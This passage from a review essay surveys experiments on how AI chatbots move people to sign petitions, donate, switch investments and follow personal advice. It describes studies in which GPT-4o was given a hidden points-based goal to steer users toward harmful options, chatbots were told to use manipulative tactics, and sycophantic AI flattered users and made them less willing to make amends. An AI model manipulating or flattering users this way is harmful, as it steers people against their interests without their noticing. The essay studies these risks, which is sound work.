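People might check more carefully with a pension. If £100,000 grows at 5% a year for 30 years, it becomes about £432,000, but an extra half-point of fees each year would reduce that to about £375,000. The £57,000 difference is a good reason to get a second opinion. However, the students in Nairobi hardly reasoned any better when they could earn more than a month's income, so people who don't get a second opinion could be almost as easy to mislead about a pension as about £1.50.

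Picking the wrong fund also takes no more effort than picking the right one. Greubel and colleagues fixed the amount each person invested before any advice began, so the chatbot could change where people invested but not whether they did. Persuading a cautious saver to move money out of a bank account would be a harder test.

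## What happens when AI asks people to sign, give or invest?

The chatbots that recommended books, clothes and funds were steering people who had already agreed to pick one. But when an AI asks people to sign a petition or give money away, they can refuse. Several experiments, most from 2026, show how often people say yes.

### A real petition

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their petition experiment twice, with 8,000 British adults in September 2025 and 9,950 in March 2026. Participants earned about £12 an hour through Prolific, a recruitment platform for online studies. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and the treatment of mother pigs. Participants rated their support for the petition and the organisation behind it. They then chatted with a model, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, that was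 instructed to get them to sign.

Afterwards the researchers asked everyone, including the control group, whether they wanted to sign. Those who said yes had to open a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and submit the form. Anyone who didn't finish counted as not having signed. The organisation received every completed signature, so this is a good measure of behaviour, but signing only required people to type a little and accept some unwanted email.

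The chats raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured actions other than the one the chatbot was mainly meant to encourage. In the first experiment, people who had talked to the persuasive chatbot gave the organisation 8p more of their study bonus on average. They also made 2.3 more clicks in a dull task that earned the organisation 3p per click, up to 100 clicks. This effect is not statistically significant when the child poverty petition is excluded. When participants could switch the donation to another charity, the chat made them 11.3 points more likely to leave it with the organisation. In the second experiment, participants decided who should receive 25p, and the chat made them 6.1 points more likely to choose the organisation.

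The chat affected how people directed 25p of the researchers' money less than a third as much as it affected signing. Directing the money cost them nothing, while signing required their name and email address, so what people had to give up can't explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the chatbot had spent the conversation steering them towards signing.

The bonus varied from 50p to £4, which allows a modest test of whether the chat's effect depends on the stakes. Among people with a bonus of £2 or £4, the chat raised donations by 12p. If each bonus was equally common, the increase was about 4% of the larger bonuses and roughly 5% of the smaller ones, though rounding makes both figures imprecise. The effect therefore seems to have fallen little as a share of the bonus, but even the largest bonus was a small sum.

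Neither experiment included a group that just read an appeal and got a polite request. The control group also rated the petition at the start, but then talked about something unrelated and heard no case for signing, so the 19.7 points include whatever effect a leaflet about the cause would have had. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that a conversation with GPT-4o changed British adults' political views 41% more than a message the model had written, which means the message had about 70% of the conversation's effect. If the same ratio held for petitions, an AI-written appeal would account for about 14 of the 19.7 points.

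The participants were also paid for their time. Someone at home can close the window when a chatbot brings up nuclear disarmament, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that it may be hard to get people to engage like this outside a paid survey. Every strategy they tried worked once people were in the conversation, so they suggest that the main obstacle to influencing behaviour with AI may be getting people into it.

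### Do changed minds explain the signatures?

Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that AI's effects on attitudes are uncorrelated with its effects on signing. If they are right, the many studies that measure only opinions could be a poor guide to what AI gets people to do.

The correlation is across experimental conditions, not individuals. The first experiment tested five models with three kinds of instructions each, for a total of 15 conditions. The correlation between a condition's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing it was 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18.

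With so few conditions, neither figure is precise. The usual way to calculate a confidence interval for a correlation r is to transform it into

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

which has a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of conditions. The standard error is 0.29 for 15 conditions and 0.45 for eight. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and transforming back gives a 95% interval of −0.47 to 0.55 for the first experiment and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Combining the two gives a correlation of 0.09, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.51. The data are therefore compatible with no relationship, but also with a fairly strong one. They don't show that changing minds is useless for getting signatures.

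There was also little variation in signing to explain. The least effective of the eight strategies raised signing by 16.2 points and the most effective by 23.7, whereas their effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. Some of the spread in signing must be chance, and this kind of noise pulls a correlation towards zero. If all eight strategies had worked equally well, the test statistic for differences between them would have averaged 7. It was 22.4, which implies that roughly a third of the variance between strategies was noise. The first experiment's estimates were noisier still, because it had only about 430 people in each condition, against about 1,000 in the second.

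The evidence about facts is stronger. Participants rated how much they had learned from the chat, and across the 15 conditions the average rating correlated at 0.87 with the effect on support for the petition and at −0.15 with the effect on signing it. The interval for support starts at 0.65 and the one for signing ends at 0.39, so the difference is clear even with 15 conditions. The second experiment produced almost the same two correlations.

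Direct comparison also suggests that a chatbot that teaches people twice as much won't necessarily win twice as many signatures. In the first experiment, instructions to use facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other instructions, but the effects on signing were 12 and 13 percentage points respectively. In the second, the fact-heavy strategy raised signing by 16 points, which is still a lot, but the other strategies raised it by an average of 20.

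None of this shows whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed. They may well have been more likely to sign even if the correlation across conditions is zero.

### Winning over opponents and mobilising supporters

The chats mainly changed the minds of people who did not yet support the cause and got existing supporters to act, which could explain why the effects on attitudes and actions diverged. Hackenburg and colleagues counted people as supporters if they had rated their agreement with the petition above 5 on a seven-point scale before the chat. Supporters therefore had less room to move up the scale, but the researchers found that this did not account for the pattern.

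Suppose a chat moves one person's support for a cause from 2 to 4 and leaves another's at 6. The first person still doesn't want to sign, but the second may sign because someone finally asked. A strategy can therefore do well on attitudes by producing the first result, or on signatures by producing the second, even though support for the cause affects both people's decisions.

The strategies that did best on signing fit this account fairly well. Helping people plan when, where and how they would act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through increasingly specific promises raised it by 20.6. The most effective strategy let the model mix all the techniques freely. But the differences were small, and a chatbot that appealed to emotion or described the regret of not acting also got many people to sign.

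For safety testing, the distinction between changing opinions and getting people to act matters more than the ranking. A developer who measures only whether a model changes opinions could miss a model that is good at getting sympathisers to act. However, the petition experiments don't show how much encouragement a sympathiser would need to join an armed group. Someone who supports a tree-protection petition needs very little encouragement to sign it, while someone who joins an armed group has a great deal to lose.

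### A pound for charity

In the fundraising experiment, the chatbot asked for money directly. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, and paid them £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the most successful. The canvassers competed with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve. Participants exchanged text messages with one or the other, usually for about ten minutes, without being told which it was. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children.

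Compared with a chat about something unrelated, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 points and the AI by 21.3. People who talked to the AI were 6 points more likely to give anything than people who talked to a canvasser. Among those who gave, the average gift was about 13p larger in the AI group, so the AI did more than draw small donations from people who would otherwise have given nothing.

Typing may have put the canvassers at a disadvantage. In the same team's experiments on political opinions, the AI wrote almost 300 words per message and replied in under a second, while champion debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half to reply. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its advantage over the best-prepared debaters disappeared. They did not repeat this test with donations. On a doorstep, a canvasser could also use tone of voice and eye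 contact.

The small sums are a more serious limitation. Participants in the experiment could give at most £1, whereas AppcoUK raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, an average of £36.50 each. Hackenburg and colleagues call the stakes low. The result shows that AI beats professionals at getting people to give away a small windfall, but it doesn't show which would raise more when donors have to use their own money.

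The petition chats raised donations by 4.9% of the bonus, less than a quarter as much as the fundraising chats did. The two sets of chats involved different charities and models, but the chatbots also had different goals, since the petition chatbots were trying to get signatures rather than donations.

The differences are much smaller for written appeals. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, showed Americans six social media posts for cancer charities and let them divide a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. In one study, the average post by GPT-4.5 received 14.2% of the bonus and the average post by a person 12.7%. In the other, where the human writers were competing for a prize, GPT-4.5's posts averaged 13.3% and people's 10.5%. The larger gap is less than a third of a cent. Every participant saw both kinds of post, so the AI posts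 may have drawn money from other charities without increasing the total. Caffier and colleagues consider such gifts a minor sacrifice, far smaller than long-term volunteering.

### Advice without a request

AI may not increase donations if nobody has told it to raise money. In the lottery study by Maier and colleagues, people who had discussed the £97 prize with ChatGPT set aside an average of £4.60 less for charity than people who had received no advice. The difference could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about £10 less to £1 more. The data clearly rule out an effect as large as the one in the fundraising experiment, which would have added about £21.

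The reason was probably not that the model gave the charity little weight. When Maier and colleagues asked it directly how it would divide the money, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 attempts, but the sums it suggested in conversation averaged £36.70. It had adjusted its suggestions to the user. An AI's answers to a questionnaire can therefore be a poor guide to what it will encourage a user to do.

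£97 is nominally by far the largest sum in any of these experiments, but participants would give up money only if they won the lottery, so their expected loss was smaller than the prize.

### Policy, investments and supplements

Google DeepMind's experiments let us compare several acts under similar conditions. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each took part in a study about a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. They rated their view from 0 to 100, then either read one-sided information cards or talked to a chatbot, based on Gemini 3 Pro, that argued for one side. Afterwards they rated their view again and had the chance to act on it.

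The researchers counted a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint towards the chatbot's side. They counted it as strengthened if a person who was neutral or already leaned that way moved at least half of the remaining distance to full agreement. Everyone then had one chance to do something free and one chance to use part of a bonus.

| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with a goal only | Chatbot told to use manipulative tactics |
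|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped view of a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated part of a bonus | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Switched main investment fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Asked to see a financial adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Staked a bonus on the chosen funds | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Switched preferred supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Asked to see a health adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
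| Gave up bonus money for a supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Beliefs changed more than actions, most clearly in the case of investments. The chatbots raised the share of people who switched funds by 27 to 30 percentage points, but the share who staked their bonus by only 8 to 10. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because only people who started with the other fund could switch.

A summary table in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes the petition as matching the model's goal, but according to the description of the procedure, participants always saw a petition that matched their own final view. If the chatbot argued for facial recognition and failed to convince someone, that person could sign a petition against it and still count as having signed. Similarly, people in the other domains staked money on their own final mix of funds or paid for the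 supplement they had chosen. These measures therefore show that a chat made people readier to act on whatever they ended up believing, but not how many people did what the AI wanted.

We can make a rough estimate for the petitions by assuming that everyone who started on the chatbot's side stayed there and that people on both sides were equally likely to sign. In that case, about 31% of those who talked to the manipulative chatbot would have signed a petition for its side, compared with 23% of those who read the cards. This 8-point gap is slightly larger than the 7 points in the published data because the chatbot changed both how many people signed and which side they were on. If people who had just changed their minds were reluctant to sign, the true gap would be smaller.

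The difference between signing and donating is also less clear than it looks. The effect was statistically significant only for petitions, but if we combine the two chatbots, the odds ratios are almost the same, at 1.29 for petitions and 1.25 for donations (95% interval for donations 1.02 to 1.54). This combined test was not part of the original analysis and ignores differences between countries, so it is only weak evidence that the chatbots raised donations. An equal effect on both actions in the logistic model would produce similar odds ratios but a smaller gap in percentage points for donations, because fewer people donate to begin with.

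Asking to see an adviser is an ambiguous measure of whether manipulation worked. Someone persuaded to buy a risky fund might want help buying it, but someone who distrusts the chatbot has an even better reason to consult a professional. These two reactions could cancel out and produce a null result.

In the health study, neither act changed detectably. This may be due more to the chatbot than to people's caution. Participants found it less knowledgeable and more repetitive than the chatbots in the other two domains, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safety training on health topics may have made it duller. The cards were also unusually effective, perhaps because they were written as reviews by other users. A more engaging chatbot might have a larger effect, and the result might differ for a product people had heard of rather than an invented supplement.

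In the policy and health studies, Indian participants were more likely to act than British and American ones, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. An AI developer that tested a model only in Britain could therefore misjudge its effect elsewhere.

DeepMind's chatbots increased petition signing by 5 to 7 points, compared with 13 to 20 in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues. This may be partly because DeepMind compared its chatbots with one-sided cards, a tougher comparison than the other study's chat about recycling. But DeepMind's chatbots also argued for a policy and left the petition to the researchers, whereas those in the other study worked towards a signature from the start. Together with the donation results, this suggests that people are most likely to act when the AI itself asks for the act that researchers measure. Nobody has properly tested this by giving the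 same chatbot the same arguments and randomly varying whether it makes the request.

### Hidden goals in made-up situations

The largest shifts towards harmful choices come from an experiment in which the choices had no consequences. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave 233 people imaginary problems. Some were about shopping, such as choosing a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medicine, and others were emotional, such as a conflict with a close friend or criticism at work. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful options included a product that didn't exist in the shopping problems, and withdrawing or blaming oneself in the emotional ones.

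Participants rated the options, exchanged at least ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o and rated the options again. One version of the AI tried to help. Another had a hidden goal and a scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option. All versions had the person's scores on a personality test.

In the emotional scenarios, people moved to a harmful option in 42% of cases with the hidden-goal AI and 13% with the helpful one. For shopping, the figures are 62% and 36% in the abstract but 61% and 28% in the results section, a large gap either way. A third version, which had both the hidden goal and a list of established manipulation tactics, led people to harmful options no more often than the version with only the goal. DeepMind's results were similar, and in that study appeals to guilt and fear tended to go with less change. A hidden incentive seems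 to be enough to make an assistant manipulative, so a company would not need expertise in psychology to build one.

Few participants noticed the manipulation, and more than three-quarters found the manipulative assistants helpful. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% to 29% in the shopping scenarios.

The emotional results are weak evidence about relationships because the participants were solving somebody else's problem. They had no friend to lose, and choosing a bad fitness tracker had no consequences because the product did not exist. People often give strangers advice they would hesitate to follow themselves. On the other hand, Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition, which may have removed some of the people most open to harmful influence.

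### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people from their opinion and fundraising experiments. Among the 2,782 who re-rated their opinions, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The team had not registered a plan for this follow-up in advance, but the decline is so large that this hardly matters.

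The effect seems to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. About 14% remained in the later follow-up, whereas almost nothing would have been left after ten months if the effect had kept shrinking at the first month's rate. The two results come from different models and conversations, so the comparison is rough.

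Other studies have found longer-lasting effects. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot's influence on moral judgements lasted at least two weeks, but only about 50 people took part and the two-week result was barely statistically significant. In health care, *Directional AI Advice* (2026) found that patients' access to a chatbot still affected medical testing three to six months later, possibly because some of them kept consulting other AI tools.

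The donation result did not last. About four and a half months after the fundraising chats, participants received a new £1 bonus and decided again how much to give. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second decision. The AI group gave 1.4 points more than the canvasser group (confidence interval −2.2 to 5.0), compared with 14.7 points more originally, so at most about a third of the original gap remained.

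But Save the Children kept the money from the first decision. Fading does little to protect people from quick, irreversible acts, such as transferring money to a fraudster. It protects them better when a single chat encourages them to resign or leave a partner, since those decisions usually take longer.

Repeated contact could change this. The petition signers had agreed to receive emails, so the organisation can keep making requests long after the chatbot's influence has faded. Whether signing also makes people more willing to take further action is a separate question. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest studying repeated conversations in future research, because their follow-up measured only the remaining effect of the original ones.

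### What the acts cost

Apart from the lottery prize, the largest sum anyone in these experiments could give away was £4, or about 20 minutes' pay at the rate the petition study offered. Participants had only just received most of the money they could give. None of the acts put a job, a friendship or anyone's health at serious risk, and few took more than a couple of minutes. The vaccine trials required a little more, because people had to visit a clinic. The table lists the acts roughly in order of how much people could lose by doing them, with effects in percentage points unless it says otherwise.

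| Act | Most it could cost | Effect of the AI | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a harmful option in an imaginary situation | Nothing | 42% against 13% (emotional); 61–62% against 28–36% (shopping) | Sabour and colleagues |
| Directing 25p of research money to a charity | Nothing | +6.1 | Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions |
| Leaving a donation with the organisation | Nothing | +11.3 | Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions |
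| Agreeing to sign an anonymous petition | A moment | +5 to +7 | Akbulut and colleagues |
| Asking to see a financial adviser | Some time later on | +2 to +3, could be chance | Akbulut and colleagues |
| Asking to see a health adviser | Some time later on | +1, could be chance | Akbulut and colleagues |
| Signing a real petition | Name, email address and later emails | +12.8 and +19.7 | Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions |
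| Clicking to raise money | 100 clicks | +2.3 clicks, partly due to one petition | Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions |
| Giving to a charity after reading a post | 10 cents | +1.5 and +2.8 points of the bonus per post, compared with human writers | Caffier and colleagues |
| Staking a £1 bonus on chosen funds | 50p | +8 to +10 | Akbulut and colleagues |
| Giving part of a £1 bonus | £1 | +21.3 points of the bonus | Hackenburg and colleagues, fundraising |
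| Giving part of a new £1 bonus months later | £1 | None detectable | Hackenburg and colleagues, fundraising |
| Paying for a supplement trial | A small bonus | 0 to +1, could be chance | Akbulut and colleagues |
| Donating to a campaign group | £3 | +2 to +3, could be chance for each chatbot | Akbulut and colleagues |
| Giving part of a bonus of 50p to £4 | £4 | +8p | Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions |
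| Promising part of a lottery prize | £97, but only after winning | £4.60 less, could be chance; the AI had no instructions to persuade | Maier and colleagues |

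## Do people act on AI advice about their own lives?

Researchers chose the subject in the experiments on petitions, donations and funds, but many people bring their own problems to chatbots, such as a bad back, a dull job or a distant partner. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (*LLMs as Oracles*, 2026) analysed 68,000 prompts from public datasets and found that between 2023 and 2026 people increasingly treated AI as an authority on subjective personal questions, including what they should do. Younger users did this more. The team also analysed the chat histories of 52 volunteers, who were often unaware that they used AI this way.

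### The personal-advice trial

The best evidence on whether people act on AI advice about their own lives comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 adults broadly representative of the British population. Each participant chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about possible problems, such as sleeping badly or feeling undervalued at work. Most then spent 20 minutes discussing one of their problems with GPT-4o, while a randomly chosen control group talked to it about a hobby or interest.

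About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice. In the control group, 59.5% said the same, because GPT-4o tends to offer suggestions even in conversations about topics such as gardening. The gap is 16 percentage points, or an odds ratio of about 2.1. People most often reported following advice about health (73.0%), then relationships (70.5%) and careers (64.8%).

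### Did people follow high-stakes advice less often?

Luettgau and colleagues also tested whether people became more cautious as the stakes rose. They had GPT-4o pick out the most important piece of advice in each transcript and score it on three scales.

| Scale | Examples at the low end | Examples at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Reading something, a small purchase | Marriage, divorce, a major career change |
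| Reversibility | Sending a message, a minor purchase | A public statement, certain medical decisions |
| Time needed | Up to five minutes | More than eight hours |

They combined the three into a single stakes score, giving time less weight than the other two. The score made no detectable difference to whether people followed the advice, and more than 60% still followed it when the stakes were high. This is the most direct evidence on whether AI influence extends to large decisions. At face value, it suggests that people follow advice to change career almost as readily as advice to go for a walk.

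However, Luettgau and colleagues say that most people brought relatively low-stakes issues, and only seven participants fell into the "very high" stakes group, too few to plot. The result therefore mainly compares minor advice with moderately important advice.

The data are also consistent with people following advice less as the stakes rise. The best estimate is that each extra point on the stakes score reduced the odds of following the advice by about 8%. That could be chance, but the true reduction could be as much as 16% per point, which would halve the odds over four points.

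A later version of the trial, with 6,474 people and three AI models, may have detected such a decline. People followed advice slightly less often when the matter was more important, but still followed more than 65% of high-stakes advice, according to *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), a summary on the personal Japanese website ぱふぅ家のホームページ.

The scoring may also have hidden a difference. The stakes score was based on the most important suggestion in a conversation, but participants only answered yes or no when asked whether they had followed the advice. If a chatbot suggests retraining as a nurse and also taking a proper lunch break, someone who only takes the lunch break can truthfully say yes.

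Luettgau and colleagues measured the severity of people's problems by combining participants' own ratings with GPT-4o's. Severity was only weakly correlated with the stakes of the advice (0.18). For example, someone with severe depression may get the low-stakes suggestion to keep a diary. People with problems of intermediate severity were the most likely to follow the advice. Those with very severe problems were the least likely, but 62% of them said they had followed it. People with trivial problems may not bother to act, and people with very severe ones may be unable to, or may already have tried what the chatbot suggests.

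### How much did the advice change?

The share of people who follow advice can be very different from the share whose behaviour it changes. Suppose a chatbot advises 100 employees to ask for a pay rise and 65 of them do. If 60 of those 65 would have asked anyway, the advice changed what five people did.

The control group in the UK trial also got advice, about hobbies such as gardening, so we can't tell how many people would have acted without any. People reported following advice about a personal problem 16 points more often than advice about a hobby, perhaps because the problem was more pressing. A better control group would have had the same kinds of problems, received no advice, and later reported whether they had done similar things. Maier and colleagues did include a no-advice group in the lottery study, and they found no detectable effect.

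People may follow high-stakes advice as often as trivial advice because of who receives it. A chatbot is more likely to suggest resigning to someone who has just spent ten minutes complaining about their job. Even if that advice pushed people as strongly as the petition chat does in the threshold model, 60% would resign only if about 39% would have done so anyway. So if 60% do resign, many were probably already close to resigning, like Levitt's undecided coin-tossers. Luettgau and colleagues did not randomise the stakes, for ethical reasons, so they can't rule this out.

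People were more likely to follow advice they had rated as surprising. Advice to do what someone already intends should not surprise them, so this suggests that people did more than carry out existing plans. The finding is only a correlation, but it would be hard to explain if the chatbot had no effect on what people did.

Participants may also have exaggerated how much they followed the advice. The researchers paid them to come back and asked whether they had followed it, so "yes" may have seemed the polite answer. Levitt could compare some people's reports with those of their friends, but the UK trial had no such check.

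The study also can't show whether people would reject bad advice. A second AI model checked every reply before participants saw it, and GPT-4o rewrote any that seemed harmful. Without this filter, 22 participants, about 1%, would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. Luettgau and colleagues worry that people did not rely on the AI less when more was at stake. But most of the advice was presumably sensible, and following sensible advice to see a doctor isn't reckless.

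The well-being results suggest that few people changed their lives much. At the follow-up, people who had discussed a personal problem were doing no better or worse on average than people who had discussed a hobby. Big changes at work or at home would probably have affected how people felt, although benefits to some may have offset harm to others in the average.

### Jobs and money

It is hard to find a study that gives people AI advice and then checks independently whether they resigned, moved their savings or left a partner. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes a trial by Soh and colleagues that may come closest to a real career decision. Students, and later a larger online sample, spent four days doing exercises about their careers, either in conversation with GPT-4o or alone in an online journal. Those who talked to the AI ended up less committed to their career plans.

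This comparison is better evidence of what an AI can change than the one with hobby chats, because both groups worked through the same exercises. But Soh and colleagues measured commitment with questionnaires, and people can doubt a career for decades without leaving it. The doubts may also have been healthy, since the exercises were meant to make people reflect.

Evidence about money is weaker. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a survey of 2,000 American adults in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. That would be a much larger cost than any in the persuasion experiments. However, the survey came from Pearl.com, a professional services platform that may benefit if people distrust chatbots. People who lose money also have a reason to blame their adviser, and the 19% figure doesn't show how many would have made the same investment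 without the chatbot's advice.

MIT Sloan describes a study in which 1,000 adults wrote their own requests for AI advice on spending and investing. The researchers then simulated what could happen to people who followed the AI's answers from age 22 to 89. The simulation can show how good the advice is, but not whether people would follow it, because the researchers assumed they would.

### Advice that draws on personal information

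The UK trial randomly assigned half of the people who discussed a personal problem to a version of GPT-4o that had their demographic details and survey answers. This raised the share who said they had followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The interval for the difference, 0.2 to 8 points, only just excludes zero. But because assignment was random and both groups discussed personal problems, this is stronger evidence than the comparison with hobbies that something about the AI changed what people did, or at least what they said they did. Telling the model to give specific, practical advice made no detectable difference.

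In the Google DeepMind study *Tailored to you*, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, five days in a row. One version of the chatbot had no information about them, another received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had a profile from a long questionnaire. After the first conversation, people were less willing to take advice from either personalised version than from the unpersonalised one (d = 0.35 and 0.41).

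The version with a memory had no stored information about users on the first day, so that information can't have caused the difference. *Tailored to you* suggests that the instructions to personalise may have changed how the model behaved. People may be put off by a chatbot that acts familiar when they have just met it. Willingness to take advice rose in all three groups over the week, and the people whose chatbot had a profile partly caught up.

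These results don't necessarily conflict with the UK trial, because people rated the advice straight after each chat and nobody checked later what they had done. But together, the two studies give little support to the idea that an AI becomes far more influential once it knows someone's details. Neither study tested an AI with as much information as a real assistant may have, such as years of emails.

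Talking to a chatbot every day may also change whom people consult. By the end of the week, people who had used the ordinary chatbot or the one with a memory had become less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. People whose chatbot had a profile stayed about as comfortable with friends and experts as before. A decline would matter most for large decisions, where a sceptical friend or a doctor can catch a mistake. But everyone in the study talked to an AI, so the study can't show that the conversations caused the decline.

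### Flattering advice after a quarrel

Chatbots often tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) gives the example of a user who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The AI called this "unconventional" but said it came from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked 800 people to recall a real quarrel and discuss it with an AI over eight rounds of messages. Half talked to a flattering AI and half to one that did not automatically take their side. The flattering AI made people surer that they had been right, and lowered their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship by about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, or 10%. In a separate experiment,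 804 people read about somebody else's quarrel and an AI's response to it, and answered as if they were the person involved. The flattering response lowered that willingness by about 1.5 points, or 28%.

The effect was about a third as large when people discussed their own lives. This fits the suspicion that made-up situations exaggerate AI's influence, but the experiments differed in other ways too. Most people thought the user was in the wrong in the imaginary quarrels, whereas the real ones were chosen to be ambiguous. Cheng and colleagues also chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid upsetting anyone, so the result may not apply to a marriage in crisis.

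In the published version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report three experiments with 2,405 people in total and find that AI models endorse users' actions 49% more often than humans do. The experiments measured people's willingness to make amends, and behaviour usually changes less than intentions. Because the experiments compared a flattering AI with a non-flattering one, they also don't show whether the flattering AI made people more stubborn than they would have been without advice or the other AI made them more conciliatory.

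Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a range of decisions, most with real payments, such as how to invest money or whether to share it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and a comparison group talked to no AI. The chatbot flattered the others and gave 63% more arguments for their initial leaning than against it. Yet the gap between the choices of people with opposite leanings was 0.22 standard deviations smaller among those who used the chatbot than among those who didn't. Making the chatbot more flattering weakened this effect, but still did not push people further apart than having no chat.

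Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% wrongly expected the chatbot to push people further in the direction they already leaned. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that the chatbot's useful information outweighed its flattery.

That explanation may not apply to personal disputes. A chatbot can explain how a risky investment works, but it usually gets only one person's account of an argument between sisters, a problem in a marriage or a dispute with a boss. Cheng and colleagues found that their flattering AI mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, so it may have left out information that could have changed someone's mind.

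### A month with a friendly AI

A single conversation may not show how much an AI influences someone who talks to it every day. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They altered the model's internal activity to make the chatbot warmer and more personal for some people and colder and more formal for others. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal matters or politics.

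The warm versions were at first 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more engaging after 20 conversations. People still became more attached to them, reporting more sadness when conversations ended (by 6 points) and more interest in having an AI companion in future (by about 6 points). In a separate group that had only one conversation, the warm versions had no detectable effect on that interest a month later. Studies of single chats could therefore miss an influence that takes weeks to develop.

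People became most attached to the moderately warm version, while the warmest one put them off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was somewhat less warm than the moderately warm version.

The study also measured reliance, which included wanting to discuss problems with the AI and acting on its advice. The subject of the conversations affected reliance more than the AI's warmth did. Warm versions raised it by 2.7 points, while discussing personal matters rather than politics raised it by 8.6 points. The gap between personal and political conversations grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Some of this gap is unsurprising, since a chat about a sick parent gives people more to act on than a chat about tax policy, but its growth suggests that reliance can build up with use.

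At the end, people could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. This was one of the few measures of what people did rather than what they reported, but they gave up very little to do it. After four weeks, people who used the warm and cold versions had similar levels of loneliness and social contact, so the attachment had not detectably pulled people away from friends and family. Someone who spends hours a day with an AI companion might be affected differently.

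## Do small commitments lead to large ones?

Few people would join a sect or send their savings to a stranger after one conversation. But they might agree to something smaller, such as attending a free dinner or trying an app, and a persuader who stays in touch can then ask for a little more. If each step makes the next one easier, an AI that at first gets only signatures and small sums of money from people could eventually get them to do things they would have refused at the start. Psychologists have tested this idea since the 1960s, mostly with human persuaders and only two steps.

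### The foot in the door

In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published two experiments with Californian householders. In the first, they phoned housewives and asked a few questions about soap. Three days later they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house listing every product in the cupboards. About 53% of the women who had answered the soap questions agreed, compared with 22% of those who had not been contacted before.

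In the second experiment, they asked people to put a large, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" on their front lawn. Only 17% agreed when this was the first request. Among people who had accepted a tiny sign about safe driving two weeks earlier, 76% agreed. Even signing a petition to keep California beautiful, which had nothing to do with driving, raised agreement to about 47%.

Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door technique. Freedman and Fraser found that a signature almost tripled agreement to a much bigger request. That looks alarming for AI, but they recorded only whether people said yes, not whether they would have gone through with it.

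Later studies found much smaller effects. In a 1983 meta-analysis by Arthur Beaman and colleagues, nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite of the predicted effect. Another meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found a correlation of only 0.17 between getting a small request first and agreeing to the larger one, even under the best conditions. If half of all participants agree to the larger request, that correlation means about 58% of those who got the small request first agree, compared with 42% of those who didn't, an odds ratio of about 2.

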